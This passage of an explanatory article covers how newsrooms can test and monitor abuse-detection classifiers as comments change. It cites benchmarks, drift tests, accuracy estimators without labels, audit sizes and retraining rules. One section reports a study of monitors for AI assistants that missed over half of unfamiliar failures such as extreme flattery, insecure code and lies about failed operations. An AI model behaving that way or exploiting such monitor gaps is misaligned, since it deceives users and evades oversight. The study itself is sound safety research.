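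A fair check would compare a model's loss on a difficult test with its loss on new data. Søgaard and colleagues did this for seven language tasks, none of them hate speech detection. On average, results on their difficult splits, which they call adversarial, came closest to results on the new samples. The typical error of the estimate (the square root of the published mean squared error) was about 0.10 for adversarial splits, 0.12 for splits that kept the longest sentences for testing, and 0.17 for random splits.

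But most of that advantage comes from tasks whose new sample was from another collection. The three tasks with later text from the same source are closer to what a newspaper faces (the scores are again the share of guessing errors avoided):

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
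| Sorting news by genre | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The adversarial split was clearly better for sorting news, clearly worse for emojis and about as far off as the random split for headlines. Its average error across the three tasks was 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the random split. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, and none of the later samples centred on a shock. But these results give no reason to think that a difficult split predicts the effect of ordinary change over time any better than a random one.

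*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a program that divides words into meaningful parts, tested in 19 languages. When the new samples were random, random splits gave more reliable estimates and adversarial splits were too pessimistic. When the researchers deliberately made the new samples different, adversarial splits came closer. Their F1 estimates were off by 0.09 on average, against 0.15 for random splits. An adversarial split therefore gives a better forecast only if future data are difficult in a similar way, which nobody knows in advance. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, finds no single right split and recommends choosing one to suit the purpose of the test.

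The best evidence on functional tests comes from *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had three people label each of 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from everything posted on 21 September 2022. They scored hate speech detectors by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the randomly drawn tweets.

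Average precision depends on how common hate is in the test set, so the 78-point drop isn't all lost skill. A program that scores posts at random has an average precision equal to the base rate, which is 69% on the English HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, and about 0.7% on the real tweets. *NaijaHate* (2024), an earlier study of Nigerian tweets, gives the rarity of real hate as a possible reason for such gaps. HateCheck scores can't forecast how a detector will perform on live posts, but they may still help in choosing one.

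Tonneau and colleagues' results allow that comparison in six languages, with four systems in each. In all six, the system with the highest HateCheck score also did best on the real tweets. The system with the highest score on the academic datasets did best in only four. HateCheck was less reliable below first place. In English and Spanish, the open-source detector came last on HateCheck but second on the real tweets. Perspective came first in five of the six languages, so the agreement on first place is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. HateCheck may help a newsroom find an outstanding system, but these tweets come from a single day and can't show how the systems would handle a new event.

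### A protocol for a newsroom

A newspaper with a long archive can test for shocks more directly. It should first list past shocks by a fixed rule, such as every story that drew at least a tenth of a week's comments. Choosing them from memory would favour stories that caused trouble, so the list couldn't show how often shocks are harmless.

For each shock, the newsroom runs a backtest with the start of the event as the launch date. The training data and the prompt contain nothing from that date onward, on any subject. The test uses comments from the event's first few days, before anyone could have retrained the model. Moderators probably made hasty decisions during those days, so having them relabel the test comments is worthwhile.

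The results might look like these invented figures, which show the share of abuse that the classifier caught:

| Shock | Week before | First three days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack abroad | 71% | 68% |
| Refugee arrivals | 70% | 69% |
| Local murder | 72% | 66% |
| National election | 70% | 71% |
| Football riot | 69% | 67% |
| Celebrity trial | 71% | 65% |
| War | 70% | 64% |
| Pandemic | 71% | 58% |
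| Average | 70.5% | 66% |

Recall falls by 4.5 points on average, which an editor might accept. In the worst case it falls by 13 points, and the classifier misses 42% of the abuse. The newsroom should report both figures, along with the false positive rate, because a classifier can maintain its recall by flagging far more harmless comments.

If the samples are small, the worst figure is partly bad luck. At a site with 500 comments on the story a day and a base rate of 6.5%, three days bring about 98 abusive comments, so a recall of 70% has a margin of error of nine points. If the true recall were 70% in all eight shocks, the lowest measured figure would average around 63%. The newsroom should label more comments from the worst event, if it has them, before drawing conclusions from it.

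This protocol suits a classifier trained on the newspaper's own archive. The invented scenarios are a useful addition when testing a language model whose training data already covers the eight events.

### What eight shocks can show

Suppose the editor decides before the test that recall below 50% counts as a severe failure. None of the eight shocks in the example caused one. If each shock has the same chance p of causing a severe failure, and the shocks are independent, the chance of eight without a failure is (1 − p)⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

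$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

A detector that gets through eight shocks without a severe failure could still have a 31% chance of failing severely in the next one. The true chance may be much lower, but eight shocks are too few to show that. With one failure in eight, the upper bound would be 47%. Lowering the bound to less than 10% would take 29 shocks without a failure, and lowering it to less than 5% would take 59. At two shocks a year, 29 shocks would need more than 14 years of comments, and the oldest would come from a very different comment section.

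The 31% bound is too low if the shocks resemble one another. Four attacks that provoked the same insults against the same group provide less evidence than four independent tests. If the eight shocks provided only as much evidence as four independent ones, the bound would rise to 53%. The next shock may also be unlike any on the list, as the pandemic was for a newspaper whose archive ended in 2019. The calculation is also invalid if the newsroom tried several classifiers on these eight events and kept the one that passed.

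Adding 100 scenarios invented by the moderators to the eight real shocks wouldn't lower the bound, because the calculation assumes that each shock was drawn from the same process that will produce the next one, and the invented scenarios weren't.

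## Can a failure be noticed before new comments are labelled?

When a big story breaks, new comments arrive within minutes, but reliable labels may take hours or weeks. Until then, a newsroom can check whether the comments have changed, but it needs labels to measure whether the classifier is making more mistakes. Estimating this without labels requires an assumption about how comments and labels are related, which a news event can easily make false.

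### Detecting a change in the comments

New words are the easiest sign to count. A newsroom can record the share of each day's comments that contain a word absent from the training data, leaving out words that only one person used, since many of those are typing errors. At the German newspaper, "corona" would have raised this share sharply in March 2020. But the share doesn't rise when an old word such as "gammon" becomes an insult.

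Two-sample tests are more general. They compare a set of old comments with a set of new ones and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a single number for each comment, such as the classifier's score. If F(s) is the share of comments that score s or less, the test uses the largest gap between the old and new shares:

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s) \right|$$

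If 80% of last week's comments scored 0.2 or less and only 74% of this week's did, D is at least 0.06.

Other tests use embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each comment. Maximum mean discrepancy checks whether two comments from the same set are on average more similar than one old comment and one new one. A newsroom can also train a second classifier on half of each set to tell old comments from new, then test it on the other half. If it does clearly better than guessing, the comments have changed. Ben-David and colleagues used this method to approximate the divergence in their bound. The second classifier also shows which comments look newest, so an editor can read those first.

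Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They altered the new images in various ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. The table shows how often each test detected the change:

| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
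|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the classifier's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the scores worked best overall, and a newsroom already has them. But partial changes were hard to detect. When only a tenth of the images had changed, this test detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000. Removing images of one class, which is the closest equivalent to a change in the base rate, went undetected in 60% of cases even with 1,000 images.

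Rabanser and colleagues didn't test text, and scores may be less useful for detecting changes in it. They note that data can change without changing the scores, but they expect this to be very rare unless someone does it on purpose. It is quite likely with comments, because a new insult that the classifier ignores, such as "bateaters", leaves the score unchanged. People also cause such changes on purpose when they invent spellings to get past a filter.

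### Setting the alarm against ordinary weeks

As Rabanser and colleagues also note, data change all the time, often harmlessly. Their tests even found a difference between the official training and test images of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean at slightly different angles, but this did not affect the classifier.

A busy newspaper would get alarms like this almost constantly. With n old and m new comments, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant at the 5% level when

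$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 500 comments in each set, the difference is significant once D exceeds 0.086. A site with 10,000 comments a day has 70,000 a week, so for a comparison of two weeks the threshold falls to 0.007. A cup final or a heatwave could easily move the scores that much. The formula also assumes that comments are independent, but readers reply to one another and comment on the same few articles, so even two similar weeks will often produce a significant result.

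A newsroom can set a better alarm level from its own past data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ran their test repeatedly on samples of old data and set the alarm at the value that only 5% of those runs exceeded. A newsroom can do the same with real weeks, because random samples from one archive don't reflect how the news normally changes from week to week. Suppose it compares each of the past 52 weeks with the week before, and finds that half of the values of D are below 0.02 and the three highest are 0.041, 0.046 and 0.052. An alarm set to go off above 0.041 would have sounded twice that year, while one set at the textbook level of 0.007 might have sounded nearly every week.

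The editor has to decide which weeks count as ordinary. If the highest value came from an election week that the classifier handled well, it makes sense to keep that week in the list, since the next election shouldn't set off the alarm either. If the classifier failed that week, keeping it would prevent the alarm from going off for a similar failure. Comparing only consecutive weeks misses slow change, so the newsroom should also compare each week with the training data.

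Running more tests produces more false alarms. Five separate tests a week, each with a false-alarm rate of 4%, would produce about ten false alarms a year. The newsroom can make each test stricter to compensate, but 52 past weeks are too few to set a threshold that ordinary news exceeds only once in several years.

### Estimating the base rate from the flags

An alarm about changed comments doesn't tell the editor whether the classifier is making more mistakes. One simple estimate starts with the share of comments that the classifier flags, m. If recall r and the false positive rate f are the same as before, then m = πr + (1 − π)f, and the base rate is

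$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Dataset Shift*, traces this method to 2008 and notes that machine-learning researchers later rediscovered it under another name. In the running example, recall is 70%, the false positive rate is 10% and the classifier flags 13.9% of comments, so the method gives the correct base rate of 6.5%. If the flagged share rises to 19%, the estimated base rate rises to 15%. The editor can then calculate the new precision and the number of abusive comments the classifier misses.

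The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the false positive rate is really 11%, a flagged share of 13.9% means a base rate of 4.9%. More seriously, the method can't detect a fall in recall because it assumes that recall hasn't changed. In the earlier example of a raid, 100 abusive comments joined the usual 1,000 and the classifier caught only 20 of them. It flagged 159 of the 1,100 comments, or 14.5%, so the formula gives a base rate of 7.4%, but the true rate was 15%. An editor relying on the formula would expect an accuracy of 88.5%, when it had fallen to 82.5%.

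### Thresholded confidence on ten comments

Other estimates use the classifier's confidence. For a classifier that flags every score above 0.5, confidence is the score or one minus the score, whichever is larger. A score of 0.06 means 94% confidence that the comment is clean. If confidence is calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 94% confidence are right 94% of the time, the average confidence on new comments equals the classifier's accuracy on them.

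Classifiers are often overconfident, so *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses old labelled comments to choose a confidence level t such that the share of comments with confidence below t equals the share the classifier got wrong. The share of new comments with confidence below t is then the estimated error rate.

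Here are ten old comments and ten new ones, sorted by confidence. Four of the new ones use the insult "bateater" in otherwise neutral sentences.

| Old: confidence | Old: correct? | New: confidence | New: correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.96 | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.94 | no (bateater) |
| 0.93 | yes | 0.94 | no (bateater) |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.94 | no (bateater) |
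| 0.88 | yes | 0.94 | no (bateater) |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.91 | yes |
| 0.78 | no | 0.88 | yes |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.60 | no | 0.65 | no |

The classifier got two of the old comments wrong, so two of the old comments must have a confidence below t. Any value between 0.70 and 0.78 works, such as 0.75. The two comments below 0.75 aren't exactly the two the classifier got wrong, but only the number has to match. If four of next week's ten comments had a confidence below 0.75, the estimated accuracy would be 60%.

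Only one of the new comments in the table has a confidence below 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 90%. The real accuracy is 50%. Compared with the old comments, the estimate is ten points higher, while the real accuracy is 30 points lower. Average confidence is about as far off, at 89%.

Another method trains two models on the same data with different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of comments on which they disagree. It fails on these comments too. If neither model has ever seen "bateater", both will probably let the comments through, and the method will miss these errors because the models agree.

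### How far off are the estimates on text?

The "bateater" comments were chosen to make ATC fail. On a real collection of comments labelled for toxicity, Garg and colleagues found that ATC's estimates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 11.0 for average confidence and 16.7 for agreement between two models. On Amazon reviews, ATC was off by only 1.6 points. Agreement was off by 17.9, perhaps because two models that start from the same pretrained network make many of the same mistakes.

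Their photograph tests resemble a news event more closely. On new pictures of familiar kinds of animals and objects, the better version of ATC had an average error of 4 to 10 points, depending on the collection. On pictures of kinds that were missing from the training data, its average error was 7 to 18 points.

Errors of this size are as large as the losses most newspapers want to detect, which are probably zero to three points in ordinary times and four to ten when a new subject dominates the comments. Accuracy also changes little when a classifier misses more abuse, if abuse is rare. If recall in the running example fell from 70% to 40%, the site would miss twice as much abuse, but accuracy would fall only from 88.7% to 86.8%. None of these estimates could reliably detect so small a change.

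*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) addresses an easier question, whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It uses 12 signals, such as the classifier's confidence, to predict whether each of the classifier's decisions is correct. A statistical test then compares the average prediction for old and new data. The result is "suitable" only if the test rules out a drop larger than the margin, and otherwise "inconclusive". That is a sensible default for a newsroom, because a classifier can't pass just because there is too little evidence against it.

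On comments labelled for toxicity, 93.3% of the filter's decisions were correct, but all those comments came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result doesn't show how the filter would handle a new event. On satellite images, which included real changes over time and between regions, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than three points. Pouget and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee a low rate of wrong approvals unless the predictions are also calibrated on the new data. They recommend checking calibration periodically with a small labelled sample, and say the filter isn't designed for label shift.

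### Two worlds with the same comments

Any formula for estimating accuracy without labels needs an assumption. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new comments contain the word "bateaters", as in "The bateaters are back in town". The word could be what fans of a rock singer cheerfully call themselves, or it could be a slur against Chinese people, and the comments would be identical in both cases. The classifier lets all 100 through and makes 100 mistakes on the other 900, so its accuracy is 90% if the word is the fans' name for themselves and 80% if it is a slur.

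A method that uses only the old labelled data, the classifier and the new comments has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 90% would be ten points too high in the world with the slur, and 85% would be five points off in both. No such method can guarantee an error below five points here, even with a million more unlabelled comments.

Garg and colleagues prove in general that even someone who knows the old distribution perfectly, and the exact frequency of every new comment, cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new comments unless a further assumption fixes their correct labels. The term λ in the Ben-David bound is unknown for the same reason.

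Garg and colleagues also show that knowing the change is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which, isn't enough to estimate a classifier's errors. In the running example, suppose the flagged share rises from 13.9% to 19%, or 190 of 1,000 comments. If this is label shift, recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, so 105 of the 190 flagged comments are abusive and the classifier misses 45 others. If it is covariate shift, and flagged and unflagged comments are each as likely to be abusive as before, 62 of the 190 are abusive and the classifier misses 18 others. The editor sees 190 flags in both cases, but the classifier misses 2.5 times as many abusive comments under label shift.

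Each estimator relies on its own assumption:

| Estimator | What has to be true | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate from the flagged share | Recall and the false positive rate are unchanged | A raid with new slogans |
| Importance weighting | Each comment keeps its old label, and every kind of new comment also occurs in the old data | A new rule or a new word |
| Average confidence | Confidence is calibrated on the new comments | A slur that the classifier confidently passes |
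| ATC | The share of comments below t still equals the error rate | The same slur |
| Agreement between models | The models disagree as often as one of them is wrong | A word that neither has seen |

Importance weighting counts some of the old labelled comments more heavily so that the old set resembles the new one. If comments on football rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each old football comment counts three times. This works well when a familiar subject becomes more popular, but it cannot help with a subject that has no old comments. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation commonly relies on the assumption that labels do not change, and that most research so far has made strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

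Estimating something other than accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. Moreo proves that a perfect method for calibrating scores, estimating the base rate or predicting accuracy could be turned into a perfect method for the other two. All three tasks depend on knowing how the new comments relate to their labels.

### Making models disagree on purpose

Two ordinary models can agree about "bateater" simply because neither has learned anything about it. Ginsberg and colleagues developed a test called Detectron to detect this kind of ignorance. It trains additional classifiers to match the original's decisions on the old data while disagreeing with it as often as possible on the new data. Agreement on the old data takes priority because, with N new comments, each disagreement adds only 1/(N + 1) to the reward, so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than a single agreement on an old comment.

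If the new comments resemble the old ones, the new classifiers have little room to disagree with the original detector, because the old data largely determine how to classify them. But a word-weight classifier can give "bateater" any weight without changing its decisions on the old comments, so the new classifiers can flag every comment that contains it. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each concentrating on the comments where the previous ones still agreed with the original detector. It then checks whether the share of disagreement is higher than on equally large samples of old data.

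The method needs remarkably few examples. For each sample size, Ginsberg and colleagues drew 100 samples of changed data and counted how often each test detected the change, with false alarms set at 5%:

| Data | Detectron: 10 examples | Detectron: 50 examples | Test on scores: 10 examples | Test on scores: 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object photographs, recollected | 35% | 92% | 7% | 12% |
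| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97% | 100% | 16% | 87% |
| Heart patients in other countries | 45% | 100% | 13% | 46% |

These results are for the version that uses the classifiers' uncertainty, which usually did better than counting disagreements. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) also recommends Detectron for samples of fewer than 100, so a newsroom could run it on the first 50 comments about a story. None of these tests used text, though, and a large language model may be flexible enough to disagree about almost anything. Ginsberg and colleagues saw this with images when they trained the extra classifiers for too long, and the test stopped working.

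The changes that Detectron finds aren't necessarily harmful to a newspaper's classifier, although the Detectron paper describes them that way. All three changes in the table had clearly reduced the original model's performance, and the false alarms came from data that hadn't changed at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether Detectron ignores harmless changes. It would probably react to "long covid" just as it does to "bateater", since the old data don't determine the weight of either term. An alarm means that the training data don't settle how to classify the new comments, but the classifier may still have classified them correctly. Detectron also can't detect a change in the newspaper's rules if readers go on writing the same comments.

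### Adding a novelty detector to the classifier

All the tests so far apply to a whole batch of comments. A newsroom could also score each comment for novelty and send unusual ones to a moderator, even if the classifier labels them clean. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this idea on conversations with AI assistants. They trained a monitor to recognise unsafe conversations, but kept seven kinds of failure out of its training data, including extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about failed operations. They then measured how many of these failures it caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

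They tried two main measures of novelty. Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on familiar safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the monitor's internal representation of a conversation is from those of the safe training conversations, allowing for how much these normally vary. The researchers added the novelty score to the monitor's score, with a weight chosen so that the monitor caught as many familiar failures as before. To measure false alarms, they machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which the training data didn't contain.

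| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained monitor alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest score of five trained monitors | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Monitor + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Monitor + Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Monitor + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Monitor + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Novelty detection helped, but the monitor still missed more than half of the unfamiliar failures. The gain varied a lot by type of failure. With both measures, the monitor caught 70% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, compared with 46% without them. It caught almost none of the insecure code either way. Using five monitors instead of one didn't help because their scores were too similar. Agreement between models is a poor estimate of accuracy for the same reason.

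The Swahili conversations are a fair stand-in for harmless comments on a new subject. If 40% of a site's 10,000 daily comments mention a new virus and the detector flags nearly all of those, moderators have about 4,000 extra comments to read, most of them probably harmless. Perplexity alone has less than two points lower recall than Mahalanobis distance and causes far fewer false alarms, so it may be the better choice for a busy site.

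Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal cut those false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed the same. A newsroom could likewise add 20 harmless comments about the virus once a moderator has checked them. But Feng and colleagues didn't include any unsafe conversations in Swahili, so their result doesn't show whether a detector given those comments would still flag a hateful one about the virus.

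## How many human-checked comments does monitoring need?

To find out how much abuse a classifier misses, someone has to read comments it let through. At the German newspaper's base rate, detecting a fall in recall from 70% to 60% takes about 5,400 randomly chosen comments. A newsroom with years of moderation decisions on file may be tempted to use those instead.

### What moderation records leave out

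If the software publishes low-scoring comments automatically, "approved" often means that nobody read the comment. In the running example, a site gets 10,000 comments a day, of which 650 are abusive. The classifier flags 455 of these and misses 195. Suppose moderators confirm the 455 and readers report a fifth of the 195 it missed, or 39. The records then contain 494 abusive comments, so the classifier's recall appears to be 92% when it is actually 70%. If its true recall fell to 40%, 390 abusive comments a day would be published, but recall calculated from the records would still be 77%.

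Readers also report only what they see and object to. A slur in a thread where everyone shares the writer's opinion may get no reports, and a group that dislikes a commenter can report harmless comments in bulk.

Recent decisions may not be final either. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 206,724 labels that the social network Bluesky applied to posts and later withdrew. For the labels "rude" and "intolerant", the median withdrawal came 12 to 15 days after the post.

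Moderators disagree more than they may realise. Five of the Reddit moderators interviewed for *Venire* (2024) thought disagreements were relatively rare, but *The Gray Area* (2026) found that disputed cases made up 13.5% of about 4.3 million moderation actions on Reddit. When people overruled a bot, they were nearly always restoring a comment it had removed. One likely reason is that people complain about removals, while a comment that a bot wrongly passes stays up.

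Even a newspaper whose moderators read every comment has this problem. Assenmacher and colleagues gave crowdworkers 85,000 comments from the Rheinische Post, including 7,141 that its moderators had rejected. Only 419 were rejected by all five crowdworkers.

### The size of a random audit

An audit sample is a set of live comments that a newsroom selects by a known random procedure and gives to human reviewers to label. In the simplest version, every comment has the same chance of selection, whether or not the classifier flagged it or a reader reported it. The reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's score, since it could influence their labels.

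Precision is cheap to measure because the reviewers need only flagged comments. With 300 of these, a precision of 33% has a margin of error of about five points. Recall is expensive because only abusive comments count towards it, and a random sample contains few. To compare recall in two periods, r₁ and r₂, the number of abusive comments needed in each is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

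The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353. At a base rate of 6.5%, collecting that many takes about 5,400 random comments. The newspaper that Justen and colleagues studied received about 420 comments a day, so it would have to label every comment for 13 days.

| Recall falls from 70% to | Abusive comments per period | Random comments per period | Days at the German newspaper |
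|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,374 | 21,100 | 50 |
| 60% | 353 | 5,400 | 13 |
| 50% | 90 | 1,400 | 3 |
| 40% | 39 | 600 | 1.4 |

A newsroom that has audited for years knows its normal recall almost exactly, which cuts the 353 to about 172 and the 13 days to a little over six. Crowdworkers in a pre-study by Assenmacher and colleagues took 18 seconds per comment. At that speed, labelling 5,400 comments once takes 27 hours.

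Reviewers' mistakes can distort the recall estimate more than a small sample does. Suppose reviewers catch all real abuse but wrongly mark 2% of clean comments as abusive. In 10,000 comments, that adds 187 false cases, including 168 that the detector didn't flag, and lowers measured recall to 57% when true recall is 70%. A second person should therefore check every unflagged comment that a reviewer calls abusive. Mixing some old comments into each batch would also show whether the reviewers' standards have changed since the last audit.

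An editor who cares only about hate speech needs many more human-checked comments. Tonneau and colleagues labelled a random sample of one day's tweets for HateDay, and an average of 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, finding 353 hateful posts means checking about 50,000 random ones. HateDay had 20,000 tweets for each language or country, of which between 31 and 430 were hateful. With only 31 hateful tweets, a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

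Despite that uncertainty, Tonneau and colleagues found that the low base rate was not the only reason detectors did so much worse on these tweets than on benchmarks. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. The best detectors also tended to miss political hate, which made up up to 66% of the hate in the German sample but was scarce in most academic datasets. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in the academic datasets resembled those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76), but not where there was more labelled data. That comparison rests on only 12 samples, but it suggests that a newsroom should label more examples of the kinds of abuse its training data lack.

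### Sampling more at some scores

An audit can save labels by choosing comments unequally and correcting for it afterwards. If comment i had probability pᵢ of selection, it gets the weight wᵢ = 1/pᵢ, the number of live comments it stands for. With yᵢ = 1 for an abusive comment and cᵢ = 1 for a flagged one, estimated recall is

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, c_i}{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}$$

Here is an audit of 600 comments from the running example's 10,000:

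| Score | Comments | Audited | Found abusive | Weight | Estimated abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 (flagged) | 1,390 | 100 | 33 | 13.9 | 459 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5.0 | 150 |
| Below 0.1 | 7,610 | 300 | 2 | 25.4 | 51 |

Estimated recall is 459 out of 660, or 70%. Without the weights it would be 33 out of 65, or 51%, because the audit oversampled unflagged comments with middling scores. A simple random sample would need about 1,100 comments to be equally precise.

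Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, found a similar saving on real comments from news sites. Their "moderation system" was a filter of ten keywords, which was nearly 95% accurate although it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They wanted to estimate the share of toxic comments among those the filter had passed, which was 4.1%, to within a fifth of its value. The usual formula gives a sample of about 2,250 random comments. Grouping the comments by the scores of a separate language model saved up to half of the labelling, though the worst designs saved nothing.

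*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain in a simulated text classification task. Taking 60 texts from each of ten groups reduced the typical error in recall from 3.4 points to 1.4. (The paper calls these figures variances, but they are only plausible as standard deviations.)

The gain depends on how well the scores predict errors. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined grouping with weighted selection inside each group. On one set of handwritten digits, the variance of the estimated error rate was one-ninth of that from random sampling. On a set of loan records, it was only about 30% lower. On breast cancer data, weighted selection alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly.

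New kinds of abuse are likely to get low scores. Suppose 300 comments with a new slur arrive and all score below 0.1. The group scoring below 0.1 now has 7,910 comments, 345 of them abusive, and true recall falls to 48%. An audit of 300 comments from the group would find about 13 abusive ones, and the weights would correct the recall estimate. But an editor who had seen months of clean comments in that group might have cut the audit to 20. There is about a 41% chance that those 20 would include no abuse, in which case estimated recall would be 75%.

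If the editor stopped auditing low-scoring comments, weighting could not correct the estimate, because every comment needs some chance of being selected. In the table, half of the labels go to the group with the least abuse. This is close to the best division for estimating recall even in an ordinary week, because the group is so large that it can contain many abusive comments the detector missed. Wei and colleagues label a few comments from every group before dividing the remaining labels, and their method never reduces a group's share to zero.

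### Checking the results every day

During a crisis, an editor will want to check the audit every morning. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is applied ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a sequential test that stays valid however often anyone looks. It can track any bounded measure of error, such as the share of abusive comments that the classifier misses. Let U be an upper confidence bound on that share in old comments, and ε a loss that the newsroom is willing to tolerate. After t new abusive comments, the test computes a lower bound Lₜ on the new share, and it raises an alarm when

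$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

Lₜ comes from a formula that holds for all values of t at once, so if the true loss stays within ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the level the newsroom chose, such as 5%. Labels can arrive late or in batches. When Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on altered images, only moving the digits, which looked to a person like the mildest alteration, was consistently harmful enough to set off the alarm.

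The drawback is that moderate losses take a long time to detect. Suppose 1,000 old abusive comments put the usual share of misses at 30%, so U is about 33%, and the newsroom tolerates five more points. The alarm then goes off only when Lₜ passes 38%. By a common formula for such bounds, a fall in recall from 70% to 40% would set it off after roughly 50 abusive comments, which the German newspaper would receive in two days. A fall to 60% would take about 5,800 abusive comments, or seven months, to detect. With no tolerance, detecting that same fall would take about 470, or 17 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that larger losses are faster to detect, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) works on shortening the delay while keeping false alarms under control.

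A test that has run through a quiet year also reacts slowly, because it averages the new misses with months of good results. The newsroom can start a new test when a big story breaks, as long as it chooses the start date based on the news and not on the audit results. Starting a new test every day carries a higher risk of false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 days.

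Drift detectors decide automatically when to discard old data. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages of the older and newer parts at every possible split. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports a change. A newsroom can use ADWIN to detect changes in recall, including improvements, by giving it audit results. With only the classifier's scores, ADWIN can show that the comments have changed but not whether recall has, like any alarm that uses no labels.

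### Labels for retraining

Labels can also be used to train a new model, but a random sample of comments isn't the most useful for training. Active learning uses the current model's scores to select which comments people label next, usually those closest to its threshold. Justen and colleagues suggest using it to keep a comment classifier up to date with less labelling.

In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated this by hiding the labels of 20,000 Wikipedia comments or tweets and revealing them on request. On the Wikipedia comments, when 5% were abusive, a small version of BERT needed 220 labels to reach 90% of the macro-F1 it reached with all 20,000. Choosing comments at random took at least 100 more labels. With 2,000 chosen comments, the model scored 0.855, compared with 0.807 for the full set, probably because the chosen comments had a more even mix of abusive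 and clean ones.

Those figures may be too optimistic for a news event. Kirk and colleagues note that the abuse in their datasets was mostly explicit, which makes it easier to learn. A classifier that confidently passes "bateaters" would also never select those comments for labelling, because their scores are far from the threshold. A newsroom can't use the labelled comments to estimate recall, because the model selected them. It should keep part of its labelling budget for the random audit, and can add the audited comments to the training data once it has recorded the result.

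There is little evidence on how often to retrain. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because few studies show when a more complicated policy does better. The paper also notes that the old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is ready. Florio and colleagues tried monthly retraining for hate speech detection on Italian tweets, and it mainly reduced false alarms.

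*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a rule based on costs:

$$P(\text{shift}) > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of keeping an outdated model}}$$

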